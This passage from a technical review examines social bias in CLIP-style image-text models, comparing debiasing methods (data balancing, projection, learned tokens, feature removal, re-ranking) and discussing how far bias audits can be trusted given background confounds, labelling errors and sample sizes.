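### Comparing 131 models

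*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* compared 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets with 55 architectures. The models ranged from 102 million to 5 billion parameters. The researchers ran 26 association tests on each model, which produced 3,406 effect sizes. Each test measured whether the model placed one group closer than another to pleasant words or pictures. Some tests compared European Americans with African Americans, women with men, or young people with old people. Others compared flowers with insects, or musical instruments with weapons. About 79% of the results were in the direction the researchers expected from studies of people.

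A regression then estimated how each feature of a model related to the effect size, holding the other features constant. The training data was the only strong predictor. The reference point was CC12M, a set of 12 million image-text pairs whose developers had replaced people's names with a generic tag. Models trained on the DFN datasets had the largest coefficient, 0.608. For seven other families of training data, including those of LAION and OpenAI, the coefficients ranged from 0.314 to 0.399. Architecture, parameter count and dataset size had no statistically significant effect.

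A neural network selected the image-text pairs in the DFN datasets for quality, and models trained on them are unusually accurate. The study concludes that filtering for quality tends to increase bias. That conclusion is weaker than it seems, because eight of the 26 tests were about flowers, insects, instruments and weapons, where a strong association with pleasantness isn't a social bias. Those eight tests produced the largest effects, averaging 1.34 for flowers and insects and 1.49 for instruments and weapons, compared with 0.25 for race, 0.36 for gender and 0.01 for age.

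Models that did better on 35 standard image tasks also more strongly separated flowers from insects (correlations of 0.44 to 0.69) and instruments from weapons (0.71 to 0.82). Part of DFN's high score may therefore mean only that a better model has learned that people like flowers.

The link between bias and performance was much less consistent for social groups. Racial bias rose with performance when both the people and the pleasant things were shown as pictures (correlation 0.35), but most of the other correlations for race and age were not significant. The expected association of women with pleasant things decreased with performance in two of the four combinations of pictures and text (−0.51 and −0.27). The study is good evidence that the choice of training data matters more than the architecture, but it doesn't establish that quality filtering strengthens social stereotypes.

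### Model size, data size and data source

*Data Matters Most* made a narrower comparison of six models that differ in encoder size and in the amount and source of their training data. Two are CLIP models trained on OpenAI's private data, and four are OpenCLIP models trained on LAION. The researchers repeated a version of OpenAI's labelling experiment on about 11,000 FairFace portraits.

| Model | Encoder | Training pairs | Gender gap | Race gap | Portraits given a crime label |
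|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | Small | 400 million | 1.19 | 1.81 | 8% |
| OpenAI CLIP | Large | 400 million | 0.23 | 5.28 | 13% |
| OpenCLIP | Small | 400 million | 0.45 | 1.64 | 6% |
| OpenCLIP | Small | 2 billion | 1.07 | 1.30 | 5% |
| OpenCLIP | Large | 400 million | 2.18 | 2.76 | 3% |
| OpenCLIP | Large | 2 billion | 2.65 | 4.02 | 3% |

A gender gap of 1.19 means that the model gave crime labels to one gender 119% more often than to the other. The race gap is the average over all pairs of groups. (The paper calls this measure Max Skew, but it is a relative difference, not the logarithm used in search tests.)

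The larger encoder had a much smaller gender gap in OpenAI's models and a much larger one in OpenCLIP. When the test was repeated on PATA, which shows people in everyday scenes, the larger OpenAI encoder again had the smaller gender gap. It also had the smaller race gap, although it had the larger one in the original test. In OpenCLIP, the larger encoder had the larger race gap in all four comparisons and the larger gender gap in three.

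Increasing LAION from 400 million to 2 billion pairs widened the gender and race gaps in crime labels in three of four comparisons each. The effect was therefore less consistent than the paper's summary implies.

The paper's abstract also states that replacing OpenAI's data with LAION improves gender fairness and increases racial skew, but its figures for crime labels mostly show the reverse. In three of four comparisons between same-size models, the LAION model had the larger gender gap, and in three of four it had the smaller race gap.

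Relative gaps can also mislead when a label is rare. The large OpenCLIP model trained on 400 million pairs gave crime labels to 3% of portraits, with a relative gap of 2.18, or roughly 1.4% of one gender and 4.6% of the other. OpenAI's small model gave them to about 5% and 11%. OpenCLIP has the larger relative gap, but OpenAI's model has the larger difference in percentage points and mislabels more people.

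The mixed effects of encoder size are compatible with the 131-model study, where increases in some families could have cancelled out decreases in others. But *Data Matters Most* had only one model per combination, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the changes.

### Retraining on balanced data

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind reduced this problem in *CLIP the Bias* (2024) by training more than 150 models themselves, with three random starting points for each set-up. They wanted to know how much gender bias they could remove by balancing the training data.

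They distinguished two kinds of bias. Representation bias is a general preference for one gender, such as matching "man" more closely than "woman" with pictures that have no people in them. Association bias is a link between a gender and an occupation.

To balance the data, software first inferred perceived gender and occupation from each image and its text. An algorithm then gave each pair a weight $q$ between 0 and 1, which set its chance of staying in the training data. The weights had to meet two conditions as closely as possible:

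$$\left|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)]\right|\le\epsilon_R,\qquad \left|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)\,y]\right|\le\epsilon_D$$

$s$ is 1 if the pair shows a member of the group and 0 otherwise, $\pi$ is the share the group should have, and $y$ is 1 if the occupation appears. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data, and the two $\epsilon$ values are small tolerances. The first condition balances the genders overall, and the second within each occupation.

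In the invented set of 1,000 photographs from the first section, half show women, but women account for 90 of the 100 nurses and 30 of the 100 doctors. Keeping only 10 of the female nurses and 30 of the male doctors leaves equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. That removes 80 women and 40 men, so another 40 men must be removed to keep the whole set even. Balancing two words therefore removes 160 photographs, including 80% of the nurses. In the real data the loss was only about 10%.

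Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained each CLIP model on a billion image-text pairs from Google's WebLI collection and varied when they used the balanced version of the data. Representation bias depended heavily on the data used at the end of training, even if this was only the final 10%. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that came first or last. A short final round of training on balanced data can therefore correct a general preference for "man", but it does much less to weaken the link between women and nursing. The researchers recommend using balanced data from the start.

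The researchers also tried to block indirect links between gender and occupation. A cockpit looks like a machine, so a model that associates machines with men may still associate pilots with men even when the pictures of pilots are balanced by gender. In some runs, they therefore balanced gender across related words such as "computer" and "briefcase" as well. Compared with balancing occupations alone, this reduced representation bias further but increased association bias, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

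Balancing made ordinary CLIP models more accurate at recognising objects but worse at matching pictures with captions. It had removed many pictures of people, who are rare in object-recognition tests but appear in over 40% of the pictures in the COCO caption collection.

With a SigLIP model and better-filtered data, balancing no longer reduced performance. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and the share of COCO pictures with a correct caption among the top five rose from 86.0% to 87.1%. To measure association bias, the researchers showed the model a picture of a man and a picture of a woman and checked which one it matched with an occupation. On FairFace, the gap for the most skewed occupation fell from 38.8 points to 29.9, meaning the model matched that occupation with one gender 69% of the time before balancing and still did so 65% of the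 time afterward.

Google later adopted these filtering techniques for SigLIP 2. Tschannen and colleagues reported a more even split between men and women for random objects, which is an improvement in representation bias, the kind that balancing corrects most easily. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver still found crime associations in SigLIP 2.

### Removing a gender direction by projection

Few companies can retrain an encoder on billions of pairs, so most debiasing methods change a finished model. Hirota, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SANER*, describe one of the simplest, a 2023 method that removes gender from the text embedding by projection. The user first encodes phrases that name the groups, such as "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man", and puts the embeddings side by side as the columns of a matrix $U$. The next step is to compute

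$$P=I-U(U^{\top}U)^{-1}U^{\top}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any embedding unchanged. The search tool then multiplies the embedding of each query by $P$ before comparing it with the pictures. The result is at right angles to both phrases, so its cosine similarity to each of them is zero. The method needs no training and no labelled pictures.

Projecting out the embeddings of "woman" and "man" also removes more than gender. Suppose that embeddings have only three numbers, and that "woman" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "man" is (−0.6, 0.8, 0). The first number represents gender, and the second represents what the phrases share, such as being about a person. Suppose also that "doctor" is (−0.2, 0.8, 0.57), which leans slightly towards "man". Projection removes everything that can be built from the embeddings of "woman" and "man", so the first two numbers become zero and "doctor"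 becomes (0, 0, 0.57). This removes the lean towards "man" along with the information that a doctor is a person.

Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees Across Modalities*, trace the method's loss of accuracy to this step. They remove only the difference between the phrases, which is (1.2, 0, 0) in the example. Deleting that direction leaves "doctor" at (0, 0.8, 0.57), with everything except gender intact.

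### Learned tokens and SANER

Another approach, from Berg and colleagues, leaves CLIP unchanged and puts a few learned tokens in front of the text query. A token is normally a word or part of a word, but these are lists of numbers that training can adjust freely. During training, the software scores portraits against neutral phrases such as "a photo of a smart person", and a second program predicts each person's gender from the scores. The software adjusts the tokens until those predictions fail, while another training goal keeps the images and captions aligned. This requires portraits with gender labels, and the original version learned from only ten concepts.

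SANER, short for "societal attribute neutralizer", avoids the labels by working with captions. It begins by turning a caption such as "A woman is eating salad" into a neutral version, "A person is eating salad", as well as a female and a male version. A small extra layer $r$ then adjusts the embedding $z$ of the neutral sentence:

$$h=z+r(z)$$

Training pushes $h$ towards equal similarity with the female and male versions. If the neutral sentence had a similarity of 0.90 to the male version and 0.86 to the female one, the layer would learn to reduce the difference. Two further training goals keep the embeddings close to the originals and the captions aligned with their pictures. Because the software equalises only neutral sentences, "a female doctor" should keep its meaning.

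Hirota and colleagues compared the three methods on searches of FairFace portraits. The table gives the gender MaxSkew of the top 1,000 results.

| Method | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.229 | 0.337 | 0.195 |
| Learned tokens | 0.123 | 0.299 | 0.200 |
| Projection | 0.154 | 0.374 | 0.150 |
| SANER | 0.089 | 0.145 | 0.077 |

SANER reduced the favoured gender's share of the results for occupations from about 70% to 58%. Projection raised that share to nearly 73%, although it lowered the skew for adjectives and activities. The learned tokens, which were trained on adjectives, nearly halved the skew for adjectives but hardly changed it for occupations or activities. All three methods would have seemed successful in an audit that tested only adjectives.

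### Dropping features

Some methods find and delete the parts of an embedding that carry gender information. CLIP-clip, from the study by Wang, Liu and Wang, measures how much information each number in the embedding carries about the gender labels of a set of pictures, then drops the most informative numbers from both the image and text embeddings. SFID works similarly but replaces the numbers with neutral values.

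The results depend on the model and the labelled pictures. Han, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*, used UTKFace portraits to choose which numbers to drop and then searched FairFace. Gender MaxSkew fell from 0.218 to 0.133 in one CLIP model but rose from 0.138 to 0.253 in another.

A single number in an embedding often carries several kinds of information, so dropping it can remove more than gender. In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, An, Jang and colleagues (2026) first passed the embedding through a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites it as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Ideally, each entry stands for one recognisable feature. They looked for entries that were active for at least 90% of one group's examples but fell below that threshold for every other group. They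 set those entries to zero, rebuilt the embedding and mixed it with the original in a ratio of 60 to 40.

Applying the method to the text encoder reduced the gender skew for adjectives from 0.219 to 0.071, and for occupations from 0.335 to 0.162. It also reduced the share of prompts for which LLaVA's rate of answering "yes" differed significantly between women and men, from 62% to 50%. LLaVA's score on a general test barely changed.

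The evidence that the method worked by finding and removing gender features is weaker for the image encoder. With the rebuilt embedding at full strength, the gender skew was 0.105 after the researchers switched off the gender features and 0.106 after they switched off randomly chosen ones. Most of the reduction must therefore have come from rebuilding the embedding, which also destroyed useful information. Accuracy on ten easy kinds of object fell from 99.5% to 59.1% at full strength, but only to 97.5% with the 60–40 mixture. Switching off the age and race features did reduce age and race bias much more than switching off random features.

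### Re-ranking the results

A search tool can also leave the embeddings unchanged and rerank the results. Geyik and colleagues developed such methods for LinkedIn. A simple version sets a target share for each group and fills the page from the top. At each position, it picks the highest-scoring picture unless a group has fallen below its target, in which case it picks the highest-scoring picture from that group.

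Suppose the best matches for "doctor" are three men, with similarity scores of 0.27, 0.26 and 0.25, followed by three women, with scores of 0.24, 0.23 and 0.22. If the target is half women, the first four results become the man at 0.27, the woman at 0.24, the man at 0.26 and the woman at 0.23. The order within each group stays the same.

Re-ranking changes search results directly, whereas a change to the embedding may not carry through to them. Geyik and colleagues report that re-ranking nearly tripled the number of LinkedIn searches with representative results, without harming the company's business metrics. But it needs a group label for every picture it might show. An and colleagues cite a version for contrastive models that gets these labels from a classifier, whose errors then affect the ranking. Re-ranking also can't help if the collection contains too few pictures of a group, and it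 doesn't affect zero-shot labelling or captions.

### When the bias moves elsewhere

Reducing one kind of bias can increase another. *Data Matters Most* applied a refined form of projection to OpenAI's CLIP and repeated the test with crime labels on FairFace.

| Model | Gender gap | Race gap | Portraits given a crime label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, original | 1.19 | 1.81 | 8% |
| Small, after projection | 0.11 | 2.95 | 28% |
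| Large, original | 0.23 | 5.28 | 13% |
| Large, after projection | 1.09 | 0.98 | 30% |

In the small model, the gender gap almost disappeared, but the race gap grew by more than half. The opposite happened in the large model, so a company that tested the method on the small model and then deployed the large one would have increased the bias it meant to remove.

The last column shows a more serious problem: after projection, the small model gave crime labels to far more people of both genders. The rates rose from roughly 5% for one gender and 11% for the other to about 27% and 30%. Because the gap between women and men narrowed, a measure of disparity alone would show only an improvement.

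An and colleagues found a similar trade-off between age and race. Switching off the age features in the image encoder at full strength gave a lower age skew than switching off randomly chosen features (0.727 versus 0.901), but a higher racial skew (0.630 versus 0.576).

The text and image encoders can also need different corrections. In the 131-model study, older people were on average closer to pleasant things in picture-only tests, while younger people were closer in text-only tests. A correction learned from phrases may therefore do little to change how the model represents faces. For example, SANER makes a neutral sentence equally similar to two other sentences, but this doesn't guarantee that it will be equally similar to pictures of women and men.

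Correcting both encoders is sometimes less effective than correcting one. Lian and colleagues reduced gender skew from 0.203 to 0.118 by correcting both, and to about 0.133 by correcting either one alone. For adjectives, An and colleagues got their best results by correcting only the text encoder in a smaller CLIP model and only the image encoder in a larger one. Correcting both gave a result in between.

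In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) tried to trace the errors to individual attention heads, which are components that combine information from different parts of the picture. The image encoder they studied has 384 heads. Its final embedding is a sum that includes a contribution from each head, so the researchers could check which contributions resembled phrases about gender more than phrases about occupations.

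They tested the encoder on 25,416 photographs of people in 42 roles. It correctly labelled 37.2% of male doctors but only 13.4% of female doctors, and it labelled 78.2% of the female doctors as nurses. They then neutralised four heads by replacing each one's contribution with its average over all the pictures. This raised the share of female doctors labelled correctly to 29.6%, and a single head in the last layer accounted for most of the change. Overall accuracy rose from 64.3% to 64.7%. Neutralising random heads in the same layers left overall gender bias unchanged, which is good evidence that the four heads carry information about gender.

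Accuracy on nurses, however, fell by 5.4 points. The encoder had been using gender to distinguish nurses from doctors, whose clothing and surroundings look alike, and without that cue it misclassified more nurses as doctors. Neutralising the same head in the last layer also slightly increased the age bias in labels for guards, though the photographs included only 29 older guards. Yasser and colleagues therefore recommend the technique for diagnosing bias and warn against using it as a remedy.

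### Can debiasing preserve accuracy?

Critics of debiasing can point to a consistent loss of accuracy. Lian and colleagues measured this loss on Flickr30K by counting how often the right photograph appeared in the top five results for its caption.

| Method | Gender MaxSkew | Right photograph in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.203 | 91.0% |
| Projection | 0.141 | 84.4% |
| Learned tokens | 0.129 | 87.2% |
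| CLIP-clip | 0.117 | 87.7% |
| Closed-form method | 0.118 | 90.4% |

The last row is their own method, and it supports their argument that the older methods lose accuracy because they remove too much. The method removes only part of the difference between groups and nothing else. For each embedding, a formula finds the point where the fraction of the gender component that remains equals the loss of meaning as a fraction of its maximum. For a typical embedding, both fractions are about 38%. "Closed-form" means that the formula gives the answer directly, with no training.

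The closed-form method also does well when a user states a gender. The researchers used it with an image generator and had people check the pictures for the most difficult prompts, such as "a photo of a male doctor". The pictures showed the requested gender 75.4% of the time without debiasing, 53.4% with projection and 74.6% with the closed-form method. For the neutral prompts with the most skewed results, both methods changed the average gender split from about 91–9 to about 70–30.

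The guarantee limits how far the embeddings can move, but Lian and colleagues acknowledge that a small movement can still change which picture ranks first. On COCO, the right photograph appeared in the top five 81.1% of the time, down from 83.8%. The method also did little to reduce performance disparities. When CLIP sorted photographs of people into roles, the largest gap in accuracy between women and men fell from 49.8 points to 47.5.

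Han and colleagues blame the loss of accuracy on applying the same correction to every query. A search for "teapot" doesn't need debiasing, so their method decides query by query. It finds the picture $y^*$ that best matches the query $q$ and applies the correction only if

$$s(q,y^*)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}s(a,y^*)<0.02$$

where $A$ is a set of phrases that name social groups. A teapot matches the word "teapot" much better than it matches "a photo of a woman", so the left side is large and the method makes no correction for bias. For "doctor", the best match is a portrait that also fits the phrases about people, so the left side is small. The software then adjusts the text encoder in ten small steps, favouring groups that are scarce among the top 1,024 pictures. After the search it restores the original encoder.

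In one comparison, applying the correction to every query gave a MaxSkew of 0.149 but reduced ImageNet accuracy to 54.0%. Applying it selectively gave almost the same skew, 0.151, with an accuracy of 70.4%. This strongly supports the idea that much of the accuracy loss comes from correcting queries that don't need it.

The selective method appears to be more accurate than the original CLIP model, which scored 68.3%, mostly because a larger CLIP model guides the adjustments. With a guide the same size as the original model, accuracy was 68.7%.

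The fairness results are more mixed. For race, the method reduced MaxSkew from 0.575 to 0.150 in one CLIP model. In another, MaxSkew fell from 0.698 to 0.351, but NDKL, which gives more weight to the first results, rose from 0.213 to 0.281. In tests on more varied photographs instead of portraits, gender skew still fell from 0.478 to 0.053, but age skew stayed at about 0.74.

The queries in the study were also easier to test for whether they need correcting than queries in a product would be. The test was right for more than 99% of them, but they came either from collections of people or from a collection of mostly objects. It sometimes failed when objects or scenery dominated a photograph of a person. It would probably also treat "a photo of a female doctor" as needing balancing, since the best match would fit the phrases about women.

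The method also slows search. An ordinary search took 4.5 milliseconds, compared with 111 for a query the method left uncorrected and 467 for one it corrected. That may be acceptable for a recruiter's search but expensive to run for a shop that handles thousands of queries a second. Han and colleagues also balanced only one attribute at a time, so their results don't show whether a page of doctors corrected for gender would be balanced by race.

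## How far the bias measures can be trusted

A debiasing method looks successful when a score such as MaxSkew falls. The score is useful only if it reflects how a model responds to the people in the pictures, but it also depends on what surrounds them, who assigned the group labels, how many pictures the auditor used and how the auditor worded the phrases. These problems add to the formal limits of the effect size and the choice of reference share.

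### Guessing gender from the objects

In web photographs, women and men tend to appear in different places and with different objects. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) measured this in four sets of real photographs used to test for gender bias. The researchers reduced each picture to one kind of information and trained a classifier to guess the person's gender from it.

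For objects, the classifier received only a list of what a detector had found. For background, it received the picture with the person blacked out. For colour, it received the picture shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, and for lighting, a similarly coarse brightness map. Each set had equal numbers of women and men, so random guesses would be right 50% of the time.

| Collection | Objects | Background | Colour | Lighting |
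|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 76.3% | 60.9% | 56.3% | 51.0% |
| FACET | 70.6% | 62.1% | 57.0% | 49.9% |
| MIAP | 73.3% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 51.7% |
| PHASE | 81.3% | 66.3% | 68.0% | 60.1% |

The list of objects was the most informative. It may have included things the person was wearing or holding, such as a tie or a handbag, which would help explain why it was more informative than the whole picture with the person blacked out. The two tests also used different kinds of classifier, which may account for some of the difference.

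Hirota and colleagues draw the problem as a causal diagram with three points: gender ($G$), the other features of the picture ($B$) and the model's output ($O$). An arrow from $G$ to $O$ stands for the model's direct response to the person's gender, which is what the auditor wants to measure. A longer path runs from $G$ through $B$ to $O$. For example, women appear more often in kitchens, and the model responds to the kitchen. In symbols,

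$$P(o\mid g)=\sum_b P(o\mid g,b)\,P(b\mid g)$$

Here $P(b\mid g)$ is how often each background appears with each gender, which depends only on the test photographs. $P(o\mid g,b)$ describes how the model responds to a particular combination of gender and background. An ordinary bias score compares $P(o\mid g)$ for women and men, so it depends on both the backgrounds in the photographs and the model's responses.

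Suppose a model labels 60% of people in kitchens "caring" and 10% of people elsewhere, whatever their gender. If half the women in the test set and a fifth of the men are in kitchens, the model labels 35% of the women and 20% of the men "caring". The 15-point gap arises because more of the women are in kitchens, even though the model never used gender directly.

### Masking objects and blurring backgrounds

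To find out how much the surroundings matter, Hirota and colleagues altered the photographs and calculated the bias scores again. They blacked out 10%, 20% or 30% of the detected objects, blurred everything except the person, shifted the colours or changed the brightness. People who looked at a sample of the most heavily altered pictures still recognised the original gender at least 99.5% of the time. The measure of sensitivity is

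$$\Delta=100\times\left|\frac{M-M'}{M}\right|$$

where $M$ is the bias score on the original pictures and $M'$ is the score on the altered ones. For five contrastive models, the score was the gender MaxSkew of the top 1,000 results, using 85 adjectives and 97 occupations as queries.

Blacking out 10% of the objects changed the score of one CLIP model by 16.6% on average across the four collections. The largest change this caused in any of the five models was 21.9%. Slightly blurring the backgrounds in PHASE produced the study's headline figure for CLIP models, 43%. Slight changes to colour or lighting never changed any score by more than 3%.

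These percentages make the changes look larger than they would to a user. In the 43% case, the average MaxSkew rose from 0.18 to 0.25, so the favoured gender went from about 60% of the results to 64%. The largest change the study reports for AI assistants that answer questions about images is 175%, from an assistant whose gap between women and men in "yes" answers grew from 0.9 to 2.5 percentage points.

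The direction of the changes also complicates the researchers' conclusion that current tests reflect the surroundings and not gender bias. Masking 10% of the objects lowered the average MaxSkew for every model on every collection, as expected if they are right. But slightly blurring the background raised it in all 20 cases. If gendered backgrounds were inflating the score, blurring them should have lowered it.

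One explanation is that a model relies more on the person's appearance when it has fewer other cues, as the contrastive loss would encourage. Blurring may also make a snapshot look like a professional portrait, which could have its own associations. Even with 30% of the objects masked, at least three-quarters of the original skew remained for every model. The experiment is good evidence that scores depend on the surroundings, but it doesn't show that the surroundings cause most of the skew.

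Altering the pictures also changed which models looked least biased. After object masking on FACET, the assistant Qwen2-VL went from least biased of five models to second most biased, though it had started within 0.07 percentage points of two others. Ramos and colleagues also found that rankings changed with the kind of picture. A small lead on one image collection is therefore a poor reason to choose a model.

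### Comparing CLIP with a gender-blind ranker

Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing the Picture*, had raised the same concern using a much simpler model. They removed the gendered words from COCO captions and built a search tool that ranked pictures only by how well the words in their captions matched the query. The tool used no image data or gendered words, so it could not respond to anyone's gender.

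On a set with equal numbers of women and men, its MaxSkew for the top 25 results was 0.25, compared with 0.24 for CLIP and 0.14 for a random ranking. The skew came from what people were doing in the photographs. For example, men were overrepresented in sports scenes and women in kitchens. A score of 0.24 on such a set is therefore no evidence that CLIP responds to gender itself.

Smith and colleagues then used an image editor to make a male and a female version of each of 3,973 photographs, leaving everything outside the box around the person unchanged. CLIP's MaxSkew fell only slightly, from 0.26 to 0.23. Scores for five models ranged from 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.22 to 0.28 on the balanced set of originals. The researchers concluded from this narrower range that the scene accounts for much of the measured bias.

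But the edited pairs also show that CLIP was responding to something about the edited person. If CLIP ignored the person, both versions of a photograph would get nearly the same score and appear close together in the results. The top 25 would then contain about 13 pictures of one gender and 12 of the other, a MaxSkew of 0.04. Even if flaws in the editing placed the two versions at random in the ranking, the MaxSkew would be about 0.14. The measured value was 0.23, higher than in either case.

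Editing a picture to change the person's gender may itself distort the bias measurement. Smith and colleagues warn that the software could overuse pink clothes for women and beards for men. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) reports that, for programs that rate image quality, naive audits with synthetic pictures misjudge both the direction and the size of bias. Edited pairs remove one source of error but need their own check, such as asking people whether the two versions differ in anything besides gender.

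### Is a gendered background an error or part of the bias?

Auditors have good reason to treat the effect of the background as an error. The effect depends on the test photographs, so a company whose users upload plain profile pictures would get a different result from the same model. The company might also choose the wrong remedy, because removing gender from the embeddings would do little about an association with kitchens.

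On the other hand, people using the product see the same skewed results whether the model is responding to the person or the background, and their photographs usually have backgrounds. The link between kitchens and "caring" may also be an indirect stereotype that the model learned from captions about women.

Whether to control for an image's background should depend on whether the background is evidence for the word being tested. A kitchen is some evidence that a person is a cook, so an auditor testing for a stereotype should compare women and men in similar kitchens. But a kitchen is no evidence that a person is caring. If the auditor removes the kitchens before testing "caring", the score will miss part of the stereotype that is still in the product.

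An audit can use matched pictures to test whether the model responds to the person, and unaltered photographs from the product to test whether it treats pictures of women and men differently in use.

Hirota and colleagues instead recommend reporting each bias score with its sensitivity $\Delta$, and suggest an optional combined score:

$$\beta=\text{Bias}\times(1+\alpha\Delta)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how heavily to penalise instability. They say that a model with a bias of 0.05 and a $\Delta$ of 10% is more reliably unbiased than one with a bias of 0.03 and a $\Delta$ of 50%. The formula agrees only if $\alpha$ is greater than 2. With $\alpha=1$, the scores are 0.055 and 0.045, so the second model looks better. Since $\Delta$ ignores direction, the formula also treats a bias that shrinks when the background changes like one that grows. Publishing the original and altered scores side by side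 is simpler and avoids both problems.

### When a model supplies the group labels

Every comparison between groups also depends on the labels used to assign people to those groups. Labelling thousands of pictures by hand is expensive, so auditors often use a model. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of audits of image generators, names CLIP as an example of the tools auditors use.

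*BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared CLIP's labels for 1,000 generated pictures with those of ten trained annotators. CLIP was right 87.2% of the time for sex, 71.4% for race and 37.9% for age. There were only three age bands, so its age labels were little better than random guesses.

*EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) shows how CLIP's labelling errors can distort an audit. The study used CLIP and GPT-4o to label people in pictures from two image generators. Of the people GPT-4o labelled White, CLIP labelled 26% White in one set and 5% in the other, often choosing Latino or Asian instead. This fits earlier evidence that the similarity CLIP computes between a face and the label "White" barely changes from one face to another. CLIP's errors can therefore come from the same associations that the auditor wants to measure.

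The generators produced mostly White people, so CLIP's mistakes hid much of the imbalance. Gaintseva and colleagues measured the imbalance as the average distance between five racial groups' shares and an equal share of 20%. For one generator, this average was 0.145 with CLIP's labels and 0.243 with GPT-4o's. After debiasing, it fell by 35% with CLIP's labels and by 65% with GPT-4o's. An auditor who relied on CLIP's labels would have underestimated both the imbalance and the effect of debiasing.

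GPT-4o's labels are not a perfect standard either. Two human annotators agreed on race for only about 80% of a sample of these pictures. GPT-4o's labels matched one annotator's about 95% of the time and the other's about 84%.

*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* reports much higher accuracy for CLIP, about 95% on race. The test took the correct label from the prompt used to generate each image, such as "a group of three Black women". A generator given such a prompt probably draws faces that fit the category unusually well, so the result likely overstates CLIP's accuracy on ordinary faces.

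Even standard test sets depend partly on models. *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) introduced the portraits used in many of the experiments above. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), online workers labelled the faces, and the researchers then trained a model on those labels and rechecked the faces on which the model and the workers disagreed. This check could have missed errors that the workers and the model shared.

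If labelling errors are unrelated to the output under test, they make a difference between groups look smaller. For two groups, let $a$ and $b$ be the shares of each labelled group that really belong there. Then

$$\text{observed gap}=(a+b-1)\times\text{true gap}$$

Suppose a model gives harmful labels to 12% of one group and 8% of the other, and 80% of the people the dataset assigns to each group belong there. The auditor will measure rates of 11.2% and 8.8%, so the gap will appear to be 2.4 points instead of 4.

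Errors that depend on what the picture shows can instead make unbiased results look biased. Suppose a search for "doctor" returns 50 men and 50 women, all the women are wearing white coats, and the labeller mistakes a fifth of women in white coats for men. The auditor will count 40 women and 60 men and calculate a MaxSkew of 0.18, when the true value is zero.

Error rates can also differ between groups. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) used an attractiveness classifier that was wrong for 23% of female faces and 9% of male ones, but argues that this difference cannot by itself explain its main result, which is about how generated faces change with the emotion in the prompt. That argument is sound as long as the error rates stay the same across emotions, but it would not apply to a direct comparison of women with men.

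In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026), the classifier labelled more images as Hispanic than either of two human labellers did. A single overall accuracy figure could hide such a tendency, but an auditor can detect it by having people label a sample of images from each group.

### How many pictures an audit needs

Even with perfect labels, a small test can miss a real difference or find one that is due to chance. To compare the rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at which two groups receive harmful labels, the auditor needs roughly this many pictures in each group:

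$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the true rates are equal. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For rates of 12% and 8%,

$$n=\frac{7.84\times(0.1056+0.0736)}{0.04^2}\approx 880$$

Halving the difference, to 11% and 9%, raises the requirement to about 3,500 because the formula squares the difference.

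The table compares this with two standard test sets, FairFace and PATA. The FairFace numbers are for its test portion of 10,954 portraits and come from *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani, 2020) and *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024). The PATA numbers come from *DeAR* (2023), which introduced that set.

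| Test set | Group | Pictures | At least 880? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | Middle Eastern, the smallest racial group | 1,209 | Yes |
| FairFace | White women | 963 | Yes |
| FairFace | Middle Eastern women | 396 | No |
| FairFace | People aged 60 or over | 439 | No |
| PATA | Older people | 1,186 | Yes |
| PATA | Indian, the smallest racial group | 834 | No |
| PATA | One race in one type of scene, on average | About 41 | No |

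FairFace's test portion is large enough to compare any two races, but too small to compare most combinations of race and gender. Of the 14 combinations, only White women and White men have more than 880 portraits. If Middle Eastern women received harmful labels 12% of the time and White women 8%, an audit with these portraits would detect the difference only about 58% of the time.

FairFace's training portion could solve this, since even its smallest combination has 2,847 portraits. The auditor must first check that nobody used those portraits to debias the model. *DeAR*, for example, trained its debiasing method on FairFace.

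PATA has a more serious problem when auditors use it scene by scene, because each scene has only 41 pictures per group. With that few, an audit could reliably detect only a difference between groups as large as 32% against 8%. The 24 scene types include kitchens, laboratories and people with guns, and the captions tested vary with the scene.

Labelling errors further increase the number of pictures needed. If only 80% of the pictures in each labelled group are labelled correctly, as in the earlier example, the auditor needs about 2,450 pictures per group instead of 880.

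Using matched pairs reduces the number of pictures needed. Suppose changing a face from one group to another adds a harmful label in 6% of pairs and removes one in 2%. The difference is again 4 points, but about 390 pairs are enough, or 780 pictures instead of 1,760. Each pair needs to be based on a different person. The synthetic set used by Hausladen and colleagues contains 18,000 pictures but only 100 underlying faces, so it provides much less information about how results vary from person to person than its size suggests.

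### Many comparisons and different wordings

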